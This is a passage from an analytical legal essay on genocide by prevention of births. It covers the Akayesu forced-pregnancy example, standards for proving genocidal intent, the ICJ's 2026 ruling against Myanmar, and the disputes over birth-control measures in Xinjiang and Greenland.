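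Schabas also argues that the prosecution need not prove that the measures succeeded, because the clause does not mention a result. When states were negotiating the ICC's list of elements in 1999, the United States proposed adding a requirement that the measures had the effect of preventing births, but the other states did not adopt it. A regime that sterilises a thousand women from a minority can therefore be guilty even if the minority's birth rate rises that year.

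The ICJ's remark about the capacity to procreate does not require proof that fewer children were born, though it may seem to. Even on a strict reading, it concerns the effect on the victims' ability to have children. The judges were also discussing rape, which, unlike sterilisation, does not by its nature prevent births, so they needed some other link between the act and reproduction.

A government that limits births across a whole country, by fining couples for a second child or forcing women to have abortions, is imposing measures to prevent births within a nation, which is a protected group. It normally lacks the special intent that genocide requires, because it wants to make the nation smaller or richer, not to destroy it. Forced abortions and sterilisations may still be crimes against humanity. If officials applied the limit more harshly to a minority, that would be a reason to look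 for an intent to destroy the minority, though it would not prove one.

### The fertility clinic in Gaza

The Al-Basma clinic in Gaza stored embryos, eggs and sperm for fertility patients. During the war that began in October 2023, an attack destroyed all of them. The UN commission of inquiry on Israel and the occupied Palestinian territory held Israel responsible and found that the attack was a measure intended to prevent births. Radhakrishnan and Shah, in *Going Beyond Sexual Violence*, quote an expert the commission relied on, who said that children from 5,000 specimens "will never exist". Israel has rejected the commission's findings as biased and unfounded.

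The finding does not depend on treating an embryo as a person, since the clause is about births. The attack imposed a measure on the patients, some of whom may have had no other way to have a child. A measure can be imposed without physical contact, as when the law forbids a couple to marry. The 5,000 specimens are few compared with Gaza's population of about two million, but the finding does not require proof that births fell.

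The purpose of the attack is harder to prove than its effect. Losing the specimens reduced the patients' chances of having children, but armies also hit buildings by mistake or because they believe enemy fighters are inside. Much depends on whether the people who ordered the attack knew the building was a fertility clinic and chose it for that reason. The commission, a fact-finding body, needs only reasonable grounds for its conclusions, while the ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence to find that a state has committed genocide. A court could therefore accept all the commission's findings about the damage and still reach a different conclusion about genocide.

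Radhakrishnan and Shah suggest that trauma from pregnancy loss, hunger and the collapse of maternity care may lead Palestinians in Gaza to decide against having children, and that this too could fall under the clause. They acknowledge that nobody has yet documented this directly. Documentation alone would not be enough, because people put off having children in many wars, and the clause applies only if someone intended them to.

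### Forced impregnation and the question of whose child it is

In paragraph 507, the Akayesu judges added a measure that, unlike those described so far, produces a birth. They wrote that in some patriarchal societies, children belong to their father's group. If a man from another group deliberately makes a woman pregnant by rape, so that her child will not belong to her group, he is taking a measure to prevent births within it. The verdict did not depend on this example, because the judges treated the rapes in Akayesu's commune as serious bodily and mental harm.

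*Forced Pregnancy and the Perpetrator's Theory of Descent* (Johari, 2026) argues that courts should abandon the example. The argument concerns societies where children belong to their mother's group, or to both parents' groups. There, a child born of the rape becomes a member of the group that the rapist wanted to shrink. Two men could then commit the same act for the same reason, and only one of them would have committed genocide by preventing births. The difference would be a kinship custom that has no bearing on the harm or on the men's guilt.

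Johari also argues that the Akayesu judgment contradicts itself, because the same belief about descent led to forced abortion in Rwanda and leads to forced impregnation in the judges' example. In paragraph 121 the judges found that killers in Rwanda had murdered pregnant Hutu women because the fathers were Tutsi, and that Akayesu had wanted such women identified so that their pregnancies could be ended. But this is consistent with the judges' example, since someone who believes that children belong to the father's group, and who wants fewer Tutsi, has a reason both to end pregnancies by Tutsi men and to make Tutsi women pregnant by other men.

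Defenders of the passage can reply that the judges described the rapist's aim without endorsing his view of descent. International tribunals already rely partly on the perpetrator's perception when they decide who belongs to a group. Johari answers that the Rutaganda judges held that perception alone is not enough to decide this, because the Convention protects relatively stable and permanent groups. Johari adds that treating the belief only as evidence of intent does not help, since only a person who accepts descent through the father could think that causing a birth prevents one.

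The last point seems to help the defenders. The clause requires an aim, not a result, and a rapist who believes in descent through the father can have that aim whatever the victim's community thinks. On this reading, a court would treat Johari's two men alike if they held the same belief. The drawback is that it would be convicting someone of preventing births when the victim's own community counted the child as an additional birth within the group.

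Some legal scholars defend the classification without relying on descent. They argue that a woman cannot conceive a child of her own group while she is pregnant by the rapist, and that injury, trauma or rejection may prevent her from having children later. The first argument is weak because a delay need not reduce the number of children she eventually has. The second is more convincing, but these harms can follow rape without pregnancy, so they do not show that the pregnancy itself prevents births.

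Bosnia instead argued before the ICJ that Serb forces had impregnated Muslim women in order to produce children who would not belong to the women's group, and that this was a forcible transfer of children. The court found no proof of a policy of forced pregnancy or of an aim to transfer children. Bosnia's argument, too, assumed that the children would belong to the fathers' group. Members of a community do not always agree about this. Yazidis, for example, have been divided over whether to accept children conceived when Islamic State fighters raped Yazidi women.

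Johari would rather base the wrong on the woman's right to decide whether to have a child. The ICC took this approach in the case of Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander, when it held that the crime of forced pregnancy protects personal and reproductive autonomy. It treated forced pregnancy as a crime against humanity, which does not require proof of which group the child belongs to. This basis is better where the aim is to punish what the rapist did to the woman. It does not cover the further wrong of using her to destroy her people, but act (b) can if the special intent is present.

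The dispute became topical again on 7 July 2026, when the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 62/18 without a vote. According to Johari, its preamble is the first state-negotiated UN text to name reproductive violence as a distinct category. The preamble lists forced sterilisation, forced abortion, forced pregnancy, and forced or denied contraception as examples, and adds that such violence may be "undertaken with the intent to destroy a group". Johari objects that this phrase covers forced pregnancy as well as acts that reduce births, which revives the Akayesu example, and proposes applying it only to acts that reduce births.

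This reads a lot into the preamble. The phrase refers to an intent to destroy a group, not to the prevention of births, and Johari accepts that forced pregnancy can count as serious bodily or mental harm. So the resolution can be correct even if the Akayesu example is wrong. The mismatch that concerns Johari also goes beyond forced pregnancy, because denying people contraception tends to raise births too. A preamble does not bind courts, but investigators may use its terms. An investigator who assumed that everything on the list prevents births would be mistaken.

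Johari's remark that the leading case on the clause was still pending is out of date, because the court has since ruled against Myanmar. According to deHahn, the court based its finding about births on the killing of infants and the restrictions on births. Neither ground depends on any theory of descent.

### Settled, contested and untested points

Settled:

- Separating the sexes and banning marriage can count, as well as sterilisation.
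- Voluntary birth control does not count.
- Partial prevention is enough, and nobody has to prove that births fell.

Contested:

- whether forced impregnation prevents births within the mother's group;
- whether trauma counts if it leaves people able but unwilling to have children;
- whether the attack on the Al-Basma clinic had the purpose that the UN commission found.

Untested:

- deception, such as secret contraception;
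- cash incentives and other pressure that stops short of a threat;
- an order to prevent births that nobody carries out.

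## Proving an intent to destroy, and the 2026 judgment on Myanmar

A government that restricts a minority's births can seldom deny doing so, because its own orders and clinics are the evidence, but it can always claim a reason other than destroying the minority. Proving genocide therefore depends largely on proving the special intent to destroy the group. The judges in the Myanmar case also disagreed mainly about this intent.

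### Purpose, knowledge and motive

Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited* distinguishes the general intent to commit a genocidal act from the specific intent to help destroy the group through that act. A surgeon who sterilises a minority woman just for the fee has only the general intent.

Someone who foresees a group's destruction without wanting it is harder to classify. Suppose a governor has all the women of a small people sterilised so that pregnancies will not interrupt their work on the plantations. The governor knows that the people will die out, but would not mind if it somehow survived. The governor has committed genocide if knowledge is enough for special intent, but not if special intent requires purpose.

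The American legal scholar Alexander Greenawalt argued for a knowledge-based approach in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent* (1999). Under this approach, a person commits genocide by doing one of the listed acts as part of a campaign against a protected group, while knowing that the campaign's goal or manifest effect is to destroy the group, in whole or in part. Greenawalt was concerned about subordinates who carry out the killing but can say they were only following orders, and about regimes whose ultimate aims are unclear. The proposal also fits how many people think about murder. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die, is a murderer even if their deaths are not part of the plan.

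The international tribunals have held that a person who commits genocide must seek to destroy the group. The appeal judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said so in 2001 in the case of Goran Jelisić, a Bosnian Serb who had killed prisoners at a detention camp. Three years later they found that Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, knew other officers meant to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica and let them use his troops. Because he did not share their aim, they convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead of committing it, and reduced his sentence from 46 years to 35.

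This is a good reply to Greenawalt about subordinates, because the law can punish them as accomplices without treating them as if they had wanted the group destroyed. It does not help with the governor, because an accomplice must assist somebody, and if every official involved foresees the end of a people but none of them seeks it, nobody has committed genocide. Prosecutors would have to charge the governor with enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) treats the choice between purpose and knowledge as still open to debate, but a claimant who could prove only knowledge would probably lose today.

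Motive is a person's reason for wanting a result, and it rarely matters here. The Jelisić judges held that someone can have the special intent while acting for money, political advantage or power. A minister might have a people sterilised so that it will die out and leave its oil fields empty. The minister mainly wants the oil, but still intends to destroy the people as a way of getting it. A kind motive would be no defence either. An official who wanted a poor people to die out so that no more of its children would suffer would still intend to destroy it.

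Delegates in 1948 disagreed about whether the Convention should mention motives, and they accepted the words "as such" as a compromise. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia, the ICJ explained that attackers must aim to destroy the group itself, in addition to choosing their victims because they belong to it. Choosing victims this way shows discrimination, which is also present when a regime persecutes a minority it does not want to destroy.

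The court added that judges deciding whether a part of a group is substantial may also consider the area where the perpetrators had power. The Muslims of Srebrenica, about 40,000 people, were a small fraction of Bosnia's Muslims, but the court accepted that an intent to destroy them was an intent to destroy a substantial part of the group.

"Destroy" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday speech. Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026) traces the ICJ's position that the perpetrator must seek the physical or biological destruction of the group. The article urged the judges to reconsider this position, arguing that they had adopted it mechanically from the criminal tribunals. None of the states intervening in the Myanmar case had challenged it in their written declarations. On the court's position, a regime has the special intent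 if it wants a people to stop reproducing, even if it would let every living member die of old age, but not if it only wants them to leave its territory or forget their language.

### The only reasonable inference

Perpetrators seldom state in writing that they want to destroy a people, so courts usually have to infer the intent from their conduct. Bosnia argued that the atrocities across its territory formed a pattern that revealed this intent. In its 2007 judgment, the ICJ replied that the intent must be convincingly shown, either by a general plan or by particular circumstances, and that a pattern of conduct is proof only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent". The evidence met this test only for the massacre at Srebrenica.

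Taken literally, that wording would make proof by inference almost impossible, since someone can invent an innocent explanation for nearly anything. In Croatia's case against Serbia in 2015, the court said more carefully that an intent to destroy must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from the acts. Croatia still lost. The judges accepted that Serb forces had killed Croats and seriously harmed others, but concluded that the forces could have been trying to drive the Croats out rather than destroy them.

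Martin points out that people who argue about "the standard" often fail to distinguish the strength of the evidence, the rule of inference, and the choice between purpose and knowledge. Suppose hospital records prove beyond any doubt that doctors sterilised 900 women of a minority without asking for their consent. The court would call this "fully conclusive" evidence of the operations. But if it were also reasonable to infer that the government wanted only to save money on child benefits, the judges could not infer that it wanted to destroy the minority.

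Critics say these rules make genocide nearly impossible to prove. Governments that may face such claims worry instead that the court will relax them. Shortly before the Myanmar judgment, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, publicly warned the court not to "lower the legal threshold", because claimants could later use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies.

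### The case against Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, and the country's citizenship law leaves most of them stateless. In August 2017, an armed group called the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army attacked police and army posts there, and the military began what it called clearance operations. Two years later, The Gambia, a West African country with no direct stake in the conflict, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention. The ICJ held in 2022 that any state party to the convention may bring such a case, because all parties share an interest in compliance with it.

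The judges looked most closely at three villages, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, and more briefly at seven others. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, they found that at least 10,000 people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and the attackers destroyed about 392 villages wholly or in part.

In the cases against Serbia, the ICJ could rely on criminal judgments by the Yugoslavia tribunal. For Myanmar it relied mainly on two UN bodies: a fact-finding mission, which needed only reasonable grounds to believe that something had happened, and the IIMM, which gathered evidence with the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind. According to the second part of legal scholar Marko Milanovic's *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the judges were somewhat cautious about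 the mission's findings but considered its methods rigorous, and they gave the IIMM's reports considerable weight. They still required fully conclusive evidence, although Judge Charlesworth had invited them to depart from that requirement.

On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It found three of the four acts that The Gambia had alleged:

| Act | Finding |
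|---|---|
| Killing members of the group | Proved |
| Serious bodily or mental harm | Proved |
| Destructive conditions of life | Not proved |
| Prevention of births | Proved |

The court also found that Myanmar had breached its duties to prevent genocide, to punish those responsible and to pass the laws that the Convention requires. It rejected, by 14 votes to one, the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. It ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to give back or replace their property, and to pay compensation where that is not enough. Myanmar has two years to report on the restitution it has made and the compensation it proposes.

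The court's finding on serious harm covered more than injuries and sexual violence. According to Khaled Elmahmoud's *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the judges held that losing relatives, seeing one's home destroyed, fleeing in terrible conditions and being unable to return for years can together cause serious mental harm, though they did not regard forcing people from their homes as genocide in itself. The dissenting judges doubted that the evidence showed severe enough harm, and warned against confusing the suffering of displaced people with an act of genocide.

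The claim about conditions of life failed because The Gambia had not shown that the conditions were objectively capable of physically destroying a substantial part of the Rohingya. The UN mission, which used a lower standard of proof, had concluded in 2018 that this act had also taken place.

### What the court found about births

The judgment deals with the prevention of births in paragraphs 357 to 372, drawing on facts that the judges had established earlier. The marriage permits and the limits on children are much older than the operations of 2017. Leaked orders about them were published in 2014 by the human rights group Fortify Rights, one of whose members later joined The Gambia's delegation. An order issued in Maungdaw township in 2005 said that couples with permission to marry must have fewer children so that there would be enough food and shelter. That reason does not explain why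 the restrictions applied to the Rohingya and not to their Buddhist neighbours. The Gambia told the court that the restrictions were part of a "comprehensive legal, administrative and coercive system to reduce and eliminate the Rohingya", as Vitug reports.

The other facts concern the operations themselves. According to Klasfeld (2026) in *The Rewind*, the court credited evidence that 1,834 women and girls were raped. It made separate findings about attacks on children.

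According to deHahn, the judges concluded that the security forces "acted with the intent to prevent births among" the Rohingya. The judges relied partly on the killing of infants, so they treated those killings as relevant to the prevention of births as well. This made little difference to Myanmar, which had already lost on killing. It matters more for later cases, because this is the court's only finding that a state prevented births as an act of genocide, and part of the evidence for it consists of deaths.

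Elsewhere, deHahn describes rape as a form of serious harm and as evidence of the intent to destroy. The judges could rely on the restrictions and the killing of infants for their finding on births, so that finding does not settle whether trauma alone can be a measure to prevent births.

The role of the restrictions is less clear. The court found that Myanmar committed genocide during the operations of 2017, but the authorities had been restricting Rohingya marriages and births for years before that. The judges discussed these restrictions in the part of the judgment on the historical treatment of the Rohingya, and later in the judgment counted discriminatory laws as evidence of intent. One possible reading is that the earlier policy showed officials already wanted fewer Rohingya births, and so helped explain why soldiers killed infants in 2017. Officials who were still enforcing the policy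 in 2017 might also have shared the intent to destroy. But the court did not hold that the marriage permits and birth limits had amounted to genocide in earlier years, such as 2010.

The judges also did not ask whether the measures against births were capable of destroying the group, although they had asked this about the conditions of life. They found that Myanmar had prevented births within the group, even though a limit of two children per couple would not by itself end a people quickly, if at all. This supports Schabas's view that such measures can be merely ancillary to a genocidal plan.

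### How the majority inferred the intent

The majority had no document in which Myanmar's leaders ordered the destruction of the Rohingya. They inferred the intent from four kinds of evidence, which deHahn summarises.

Some of the evidence concerned the years before the operations. Myanmar had discriminated against the Rohingya by law, and its army had driven them from their homes in earlier operations. Its officials and soldiers had also spread hate speech that, the judges wrote, portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat". Theilen (2026), in *Kontext Als Absicht*, regards the use of such background as a shift, since in 2015 the court saw no need to discuss the political and historical origins of the war in Croatia. Such background could be decisive in a case about births. For example, a court might view a sterilisation clinic very differently if the ministry running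 it had spent ten years calling its patients vermin.

The second kind of evidence was the soldiers' choice of targets. They burned Rohingya villages and left other communities in the same places untouched. The authorities later bulldozed burnt villages and settled non-Rohingya people there.

The judges also considered sexual violence and attacks on children, which they described as acts that "violate the foundations" of the group. They found that the rapes had degraded the victims and their communities to an extreme degree. They found hardly any explanation for the attacks on children except that the children were Rohingya. Here the evidence about reproduction helped prove the special intent as well as the prohibited act.

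Finally, the judges looked at how systematic the attacks were and how many people they affected. They found that the security forces had killed 1.2% of the Rohingya in Myanmar with genocidal intent. The perpetrators meant to destroy a much larger part of the group, the Rohingya of northern Rakhine, whom the judges considered a substantial part of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

Myanmar answered that it had been fighting terrorists. The court accepted that the armed group had attacked first, but found many features of the operations, including the killing of babies, "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations".

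Myanmar also argued that it could have killed far more Rohingya if it had wanted to destroy them. The judges replied that failing to take every opportunity to destroy a group does not rule out an intent to destroy it. Mark Kersten quotes this reply in *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) and calls Myanmar's argument legally absurd. That seems too strong, because an army's restraint when it could easily have killed everyone is some evidence about what it wanted, although outside pressure or disorder could also explain it.

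The majority then clarified that an intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference, but need not be the only intent. Milanovic considers this the most important clarification in the judgment, in the first part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). An army may want to defeat rebels, seize land and destroy a people at the same time. Judges should ask whether the wish to defeat rebels and seize land could reasonably explain everything the army did. If only a wish to destroy the people can explain some of it, they may infer that wish too.

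### The six dissenters

Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Judge ad hoc Kress wrote a joint dissent. (A side with no national on the bench may appoint a judge ad hoc. Myanmar chose Kress, and The Gambia chose Navi Pillay, who had been a trial judge in the Akayesu case.) The six had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations of human rights. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the conduct, so the intent to destroy was not the only reasonable inference and the claim had to fail.

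Milanovic's *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gave a first account of the split. The dissenters accused the majority of repeating the strict rules from the cases against Serbia while applying them loosely. In their view, even if everything the UN investigators reported was true, it did not conclusively show an intent to destroy. They also thought the majority read the word "destruction" somewhat too flexibly.

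The displacement theory explains a good deal. Soldiers who want a whole population to leave may kill some people to frighten the rest, then burn the houses so that nobody comes back. About seventy Rohingya fled for each one who died, based on the court's minimum figures. Precedent also supports the theory, because the court accepted a similar explanation in 2015 for the crimes against Croats.

It explains other facts less well. The judgment covers attacks against Rohingya who were already fleeing, and soldiers who only want people to leave have little reason to shoot them as they go. The restrictions on births also fit poorly, since an official who only wants people to move to another country does not need to control how many children they have. Still, the dissenters could answer that soldiers shoot at fleeing people out of hatred or revenge, and that a state may limit a minority's births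 to keep the minority small, which is a discriminatory aim but not the same as aiming to destroy it.

Collective punishment is perhaps the more troublesome alternative explanation, because it can account for almost any amount of cruelty. Soldiers who blame a whole people for an attack may kill its children too. But an intent to punish can exist alongside an intent to destroy, as the majority's point about multiple intents implies. The judges had to decide whether punishment alone could reasonably explain the killing of infants, the rapes, and the replacement of villages over so wide an area. They disagreed mostly about the facts, and a reasonable judge could have decided either way.

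### Criticism and welcome

Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object more generally that the court's new approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that blurring these categories will not necessarily strengthen the protection the Convention gives. The objection has some force. Campaigns to expel a minority commonly involve hate speech, the burning of villages and rape. If such facts normally suffice to prove an intent to destroy, many expulsions will count as genocide, and the special intent requirement will do little to distinguish genocide from the other crimes.

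Kersten welcomes the judgment partly because it recognises that genocide almost always happens alongside other aims, such as winning a war or moving civilians for supposed security reasons. This is a good answer to a government that claims it cannot have committed genocide because it was fighting an insurgency. It does not fully answer Cohen and Shany, because an army can have several aims without destroying a people being one of them, and that aim still has to be proved from the evidence.

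Milanovic takes a position between the two. He finds that the court loosened its interpretation of special intent somewhat but otherwise left it unchanged, and that it kept the strict test of inference. But it assessed the evidence much more flexibly, so the dissenters' complaint is partly valid as a description of what happened. Milanovic considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole, but declines to say whether he would have taken it himself. Some change was hard to avoid, because this time the court had no criminal convictions to build on.

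Others judge the ruling by what it recognises. In O'Brien's view, it brings the court closer to feminist scholars of genocide, who have long argued that men and women experience the destruction of a group differently. Sultana (2026) writes in *What the ICJ's Judgment Means for Rohingya Women* that women who survived rape and torture had faced denial for years, and that the ruling gives their testimony new weight. Sultana also stresses that the violence continues and that many survivors still cannot go home.

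Both supporters and critics of the judgment expect it to affect South Africa's pending case against Israel over Gaza. Kersten predicts that it will not be enough for Israel to argue that it acted in self-defence or that most Palestinians are still alive. Milanovic says the cases differ because most of the people Myanmar's soldiers killed were already in their power, while most deaths in Gaza came from the fighting itself, where the laws of war permit some attacks that kill civilians. The court held that a killing can be a genocidal act even if those laws permit it, but that obeying or breaking them may be relevant to intent.

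### Births prevented amid mass killing

Kersten reads the judgment as confirming that genocide need not involve killing. But Myanmar's forces had also killed at least 10,000 people in the operations covered by the court's finding on births, so the court did not have to decide whether preventing births would have amounted to genocide without the killing.

In a case without killing, the main difficulty would be proving the special intent. Without the massacres, the burnt villages, the rapes and the dead children, the evidence against Myanmar would consist of a history of discrimination and hate speech, marriage permits, and limits on the number of children. The majority would have lost most of its basis for inferring intent. Six of the fifteen judges thought that even the full evidence left room for other explanations, and several more would probably have joined them if there had been no violence.

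A claimant would then need other proof. The best would be a document stating the aim, such as a cabinet minute recording that the government wants a people to disappear by the end of the century, because the court would not have to infer intent. Without one, the measures themselves would have to be so extreme that no other purpose could reasonably explain them. A two-child limit would not meet that test, but sterilising every girl in a minority might, since a government that only wanted a smaller minority would not need to go so far. No international court has yet found that a state committed genocide by preventing births in a case where nobody was killed.

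## Birth prevention without mass killing: Xinjiang and Greenland

No international court has decided a case in which a state tried to prevent births among a people without also carrying out mass killings, but two disputes come close to it. One concerns China's treatment, since 2017, of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang. The other concerns Danish doctors who fitted contraceptive devices to thousands of Inuit women and girls in Greenland, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. Denmark has apologised, while China denies wrongdoing.

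### The measures in Xinjiang

For decades China limited most couples from the Han majority to one child but allowed ethnic minorities more. In Xinjiang, Han couples could have one child in the cities and two in the countryside, and minority couples could have one more in each. In July 2017 the regional government raised the Han limits to match those for minorities. At about the same time, officials began to enforce the limits on Uyghurs far more harshly.

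In Xinjiang, women who already had the permitted number of children were pressured to accept an intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive placed in the womb, or to undergo sterilisation. *The Danish 'Coil Campaign' in Greenland* (Lekvall, 2025), which compares Greenland with Xinjiang, reports that officials in Xinjiang had IUDs inserted by force, including in women in detention, and checked that women had not removed them. Removing an IUD was one of the "illegal childbirth behaviours" that people could report. *A Slow Death* (Dyer) relies on a 2021 report by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which also describes forced abortions and women who were found to be sterile after leaving detention.

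Some local authorities also set sterilisation targets. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who works from Chinese government documents, found plans for 2019 to sterilise 14% of married women of childbearing age in one Uyghur area and 34% in another. Families who broke the birth limits risked detention. A leaked register from Karakax county lists 484 detainees, and the most common recorded reason for detention, in 149 cases, is having too many children.

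Zumrat Dawut, a Uyghur mother of three, has described being sterilised after her release from a detention camp. Officials had fined her for her third child and threatened to send her back if she refused the operation. She later said she had wanted another son.

### What the birth figures show

According to China's own statistics, Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.88 per thousand inhabitants in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019 and 6.16 in 2021. The rate was well above the national average in 2017 and below it by 2019. These figures cover everyone in Xinjiang, including the Han, but births fell most in the south, where most Uyghurs live.

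Dyer reports that Uyghur population growth fell by 84% in three years. The figure comes from Zenz, who calculated it for the two prefectures with the largest Uyghur populations. This drop in growth does not mean that births fell by 84% or that the Uyghur population shrank.

In 2021 Zenz estimated how many births the campaign would prevent in southern Xinjiang by 2040. Chinese researchers, using data from before the campaign, had projected that the area's minorities would grow from about 9.5 million people to 13.1 million. Zenz calculated that under the new policies they would number between 8.6 and 10.5 million, and counted the difference of 2.6 to 4.5 million as births lost.

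The estimate depends heavily on the first projection. Uyghur birth rates would probably have fallen anyway as more people moved to cities and married later, and the faster they would have fallen, the fewer births the campaign prevented. At the upper end of the range, the minorities of southern Xinjiang would still be growing slowly, while at the lower end they would be shrinking.

Critics have also attacked Zenz's statement that 80% of China's new IUDs in 2018 were in Xinjiang, since only about 9% of insertions took place there. Zenz had subtracted removals from insertions. In most of China the two nearly cancelled out, because many women had their IUDs removed after the one-child policy ended, so Xinjiang accounted for most of the small net increase. The calculation is correct, but a reader who misses the word "net" will greatly overestimate Xinjiang's share of insertions. Chinese officials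 dismiss Zenz as an anti-communist activist, and he does work for a foundation in Washington that campaigns against communism. That is a reason to check his calculations, but the evidence that the birth rate fell comes from China's own statistics.

China responds that birth limits are now the same for all ethnic groups, and that Uyghur births fell because the authorities enforced the law, incomes rose, people married later and religious extremism lost its influence. It also points out that the Uyghur population grew from 10.0 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020.

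Xinjiang's birth limits were the same for Uyghurs and Han, but officials did not enforce them equally, so the shared limits are not a good defense. The limits themselves are weak evidence of an aim against Uyghurs, because they applied to everyone and a limit of two or three children would not make a people die out. However, the 2017 change that made the limits equal did not alter the Uyghurs' limits, so it cannot explain why their births fell. The enforcement can explain it, and it involved detention on a scale that Han couples did not face. The census figures prove little about the campaign, because seven of the ten years they cover came before it.

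In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang. It found credible indications that the authorities had used coercion to enforce birth control since 2017. In 2018 there were 243 sterilisations per 100,000 inhabitants in Xinjiang, compared with 32 in China as a whole. The office concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity. It did not mention genocide, which leaves that question open.

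Governments are divided over Xinjiang. Tiunn (2026), in *Sexual and Reproductive Violence as Genocide and the Prevention of Genocide*, lists 69 countries that joined a statement supporting China in June 2022, including The Gambia, which was then suing Myanmar for genocide. Tiunn argues that the evidence on Uyghur births supports a genocide case, and that governments and lawyers give too much weight to the number of dead. No international court is likely to hear the case soon, because China does not accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention and has not joined the International Criminal Court.

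### The Uyghur Tribunal

The Uyghur Tribunal is the only body to have held public hearings and ruled on the question, but it has no official standing. It was a panel of lawyers and other experts in London, chaired by the British barrister Geoffrey Nice. It began work in September 2020 at the request of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation, and gave its ruling on 9 December 2021. China did not take part. According to The Journal (2021), the Chinese foreign ministry called the hearings "a political farce" and accused the congress of paying for false testimony.

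The tribunal found that China had committed torture and several crimes against humanity, including enforced sterilisation and rape. It based its finding of genocide only on the prevention of births. *Independent tribunal finds China has committed genocide against Uyghur Muslims* (Venis, 2021) quotes the finding that China "intended to destroy a significant part of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang as such". The tribunal applied the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

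The Law Society of Ireland (2021) reports that the Uyghur Tribunal found genocide although it had seen "no evidence of organised mass killings" and rejected comparisons with the Holocaust. JURIST's *Uyghur Tribunal alleges China-sponsored genocide in appended judgment* (2022) describes evidence both for and against genocide. The authorities allowed detained Uyghurs to return to society, which a regime that intended to kill them would be unlikely to do. But they also destroyed mosques, punished people for speaking Uyghur in public and often separated children from their families.

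The panel inferred the intent mainly from the birth-control policies as a whole. In a summing-up quoted by Bitter Winter, Nice said that officials from the regional government down to local communities had come to plan for a smaller Uyghur population through contraception and sterilisation. He also referred to cases in which the measures had led to full-term babies being killed at birth, so the Xinjiang example is not entirely free of killing.

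The argument is weak where it moves from reducing a population to destroying it. Chinese officials wrote of "optimising" the population of Xinjiang, and Zenz's 2021 article takes its title from a Chinese academic's call to "end the dominance of the Uyghur ethnic group" in southern Xinjiang. A government can end a group's local dominance by reducing its share of the population, without wanting any part of the group to disappear. The tribunal answered that the people who would never be born were a part of the group.

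### Can a group lose a part that was never born?

Suppose a people has a million members, with 20,000 births and 6,000 deaths a year. The government then uses force to cut births to 8,000 a year. The population still grows, but by 2,000 a year instead of 14,000, an 86% drop. If deaths stay the same, after twenty years the people will have 1,040,000 members, which is more than at the start but 240,000 fewer than the 1,280,000 it would have had without the measures.

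According to Lekvall, the tribunal compared the likely future number of Uyghurs with the number there would have been without the measures, and treated the difference as the "unborn" part of the group. By this method, the government in the example has destroyed 240,000 out of 1,280,000, or about 19% of the people.

The result depends on a guess about how many births there would have been without the measures. If births had been about to fall to 12,000 a year for ordinary reasons, the measures would have prevented only 80,000. The method also has the odd implication that if a government kept a people at its present size when it was about to double, that people would count as half destroyed, even though everyone in it was alive and it was as large as it had ever been.

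It is also doubtful that people who never exist can be members of a group. Lekvall argues that the Convention does not protect children who were never conceived, since human rights law does not recognise rights even for the unborn. She nevertheless uses the tribunal's method to argue that a substantial part of the Greenlanders was affected. These positions are compatible only if the number of missing births measures the damage to the group, and the missing children are not themselves the part that was destroyed.

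Another way is to count the people on whom the measures were imposed. Danish doctors fitted about 4,500 IUDs between 1966 and 1970, which Lekvall calculates corresponds to 9% to 11% of Greenland's population. This method counts real people and avoids guessing about the future. But a woman who cannot have children is still a member of her people, so it is hard to say that this part of the group has been destroyed.

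A better candidate for the "part" is a community within the group. Suppose the government stops all births only in one valley, where 50,000 of the group's million members live. The valley's community will die out within a lifetime, even if the whole group keeps growing. A court could accept that community as a substantial part, as the ICJ did with Srebrenica, if it mattered enough to the whole group. Because this part consists of living people, nobody has to estimate how many children they would have had.

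Preventing births can be genocide even if the group's population does not fall, because what counts is the perpetrators' aim. A young population heading for extinction can keep growing for decades because it has few old people and therefore few deaths.

The harder problem is that the same figures can fit different aims. If the government in the example held births at 8,000 a year for good, and people lived to 75 on average, the group would shrink but survive, eventually settling at 600,000 people (8,000 × 75). If the government kept tightening the limits until births stopped, the group would die out. For the first twenty years, nobody could tell from the population figures alone which policy the government was following.

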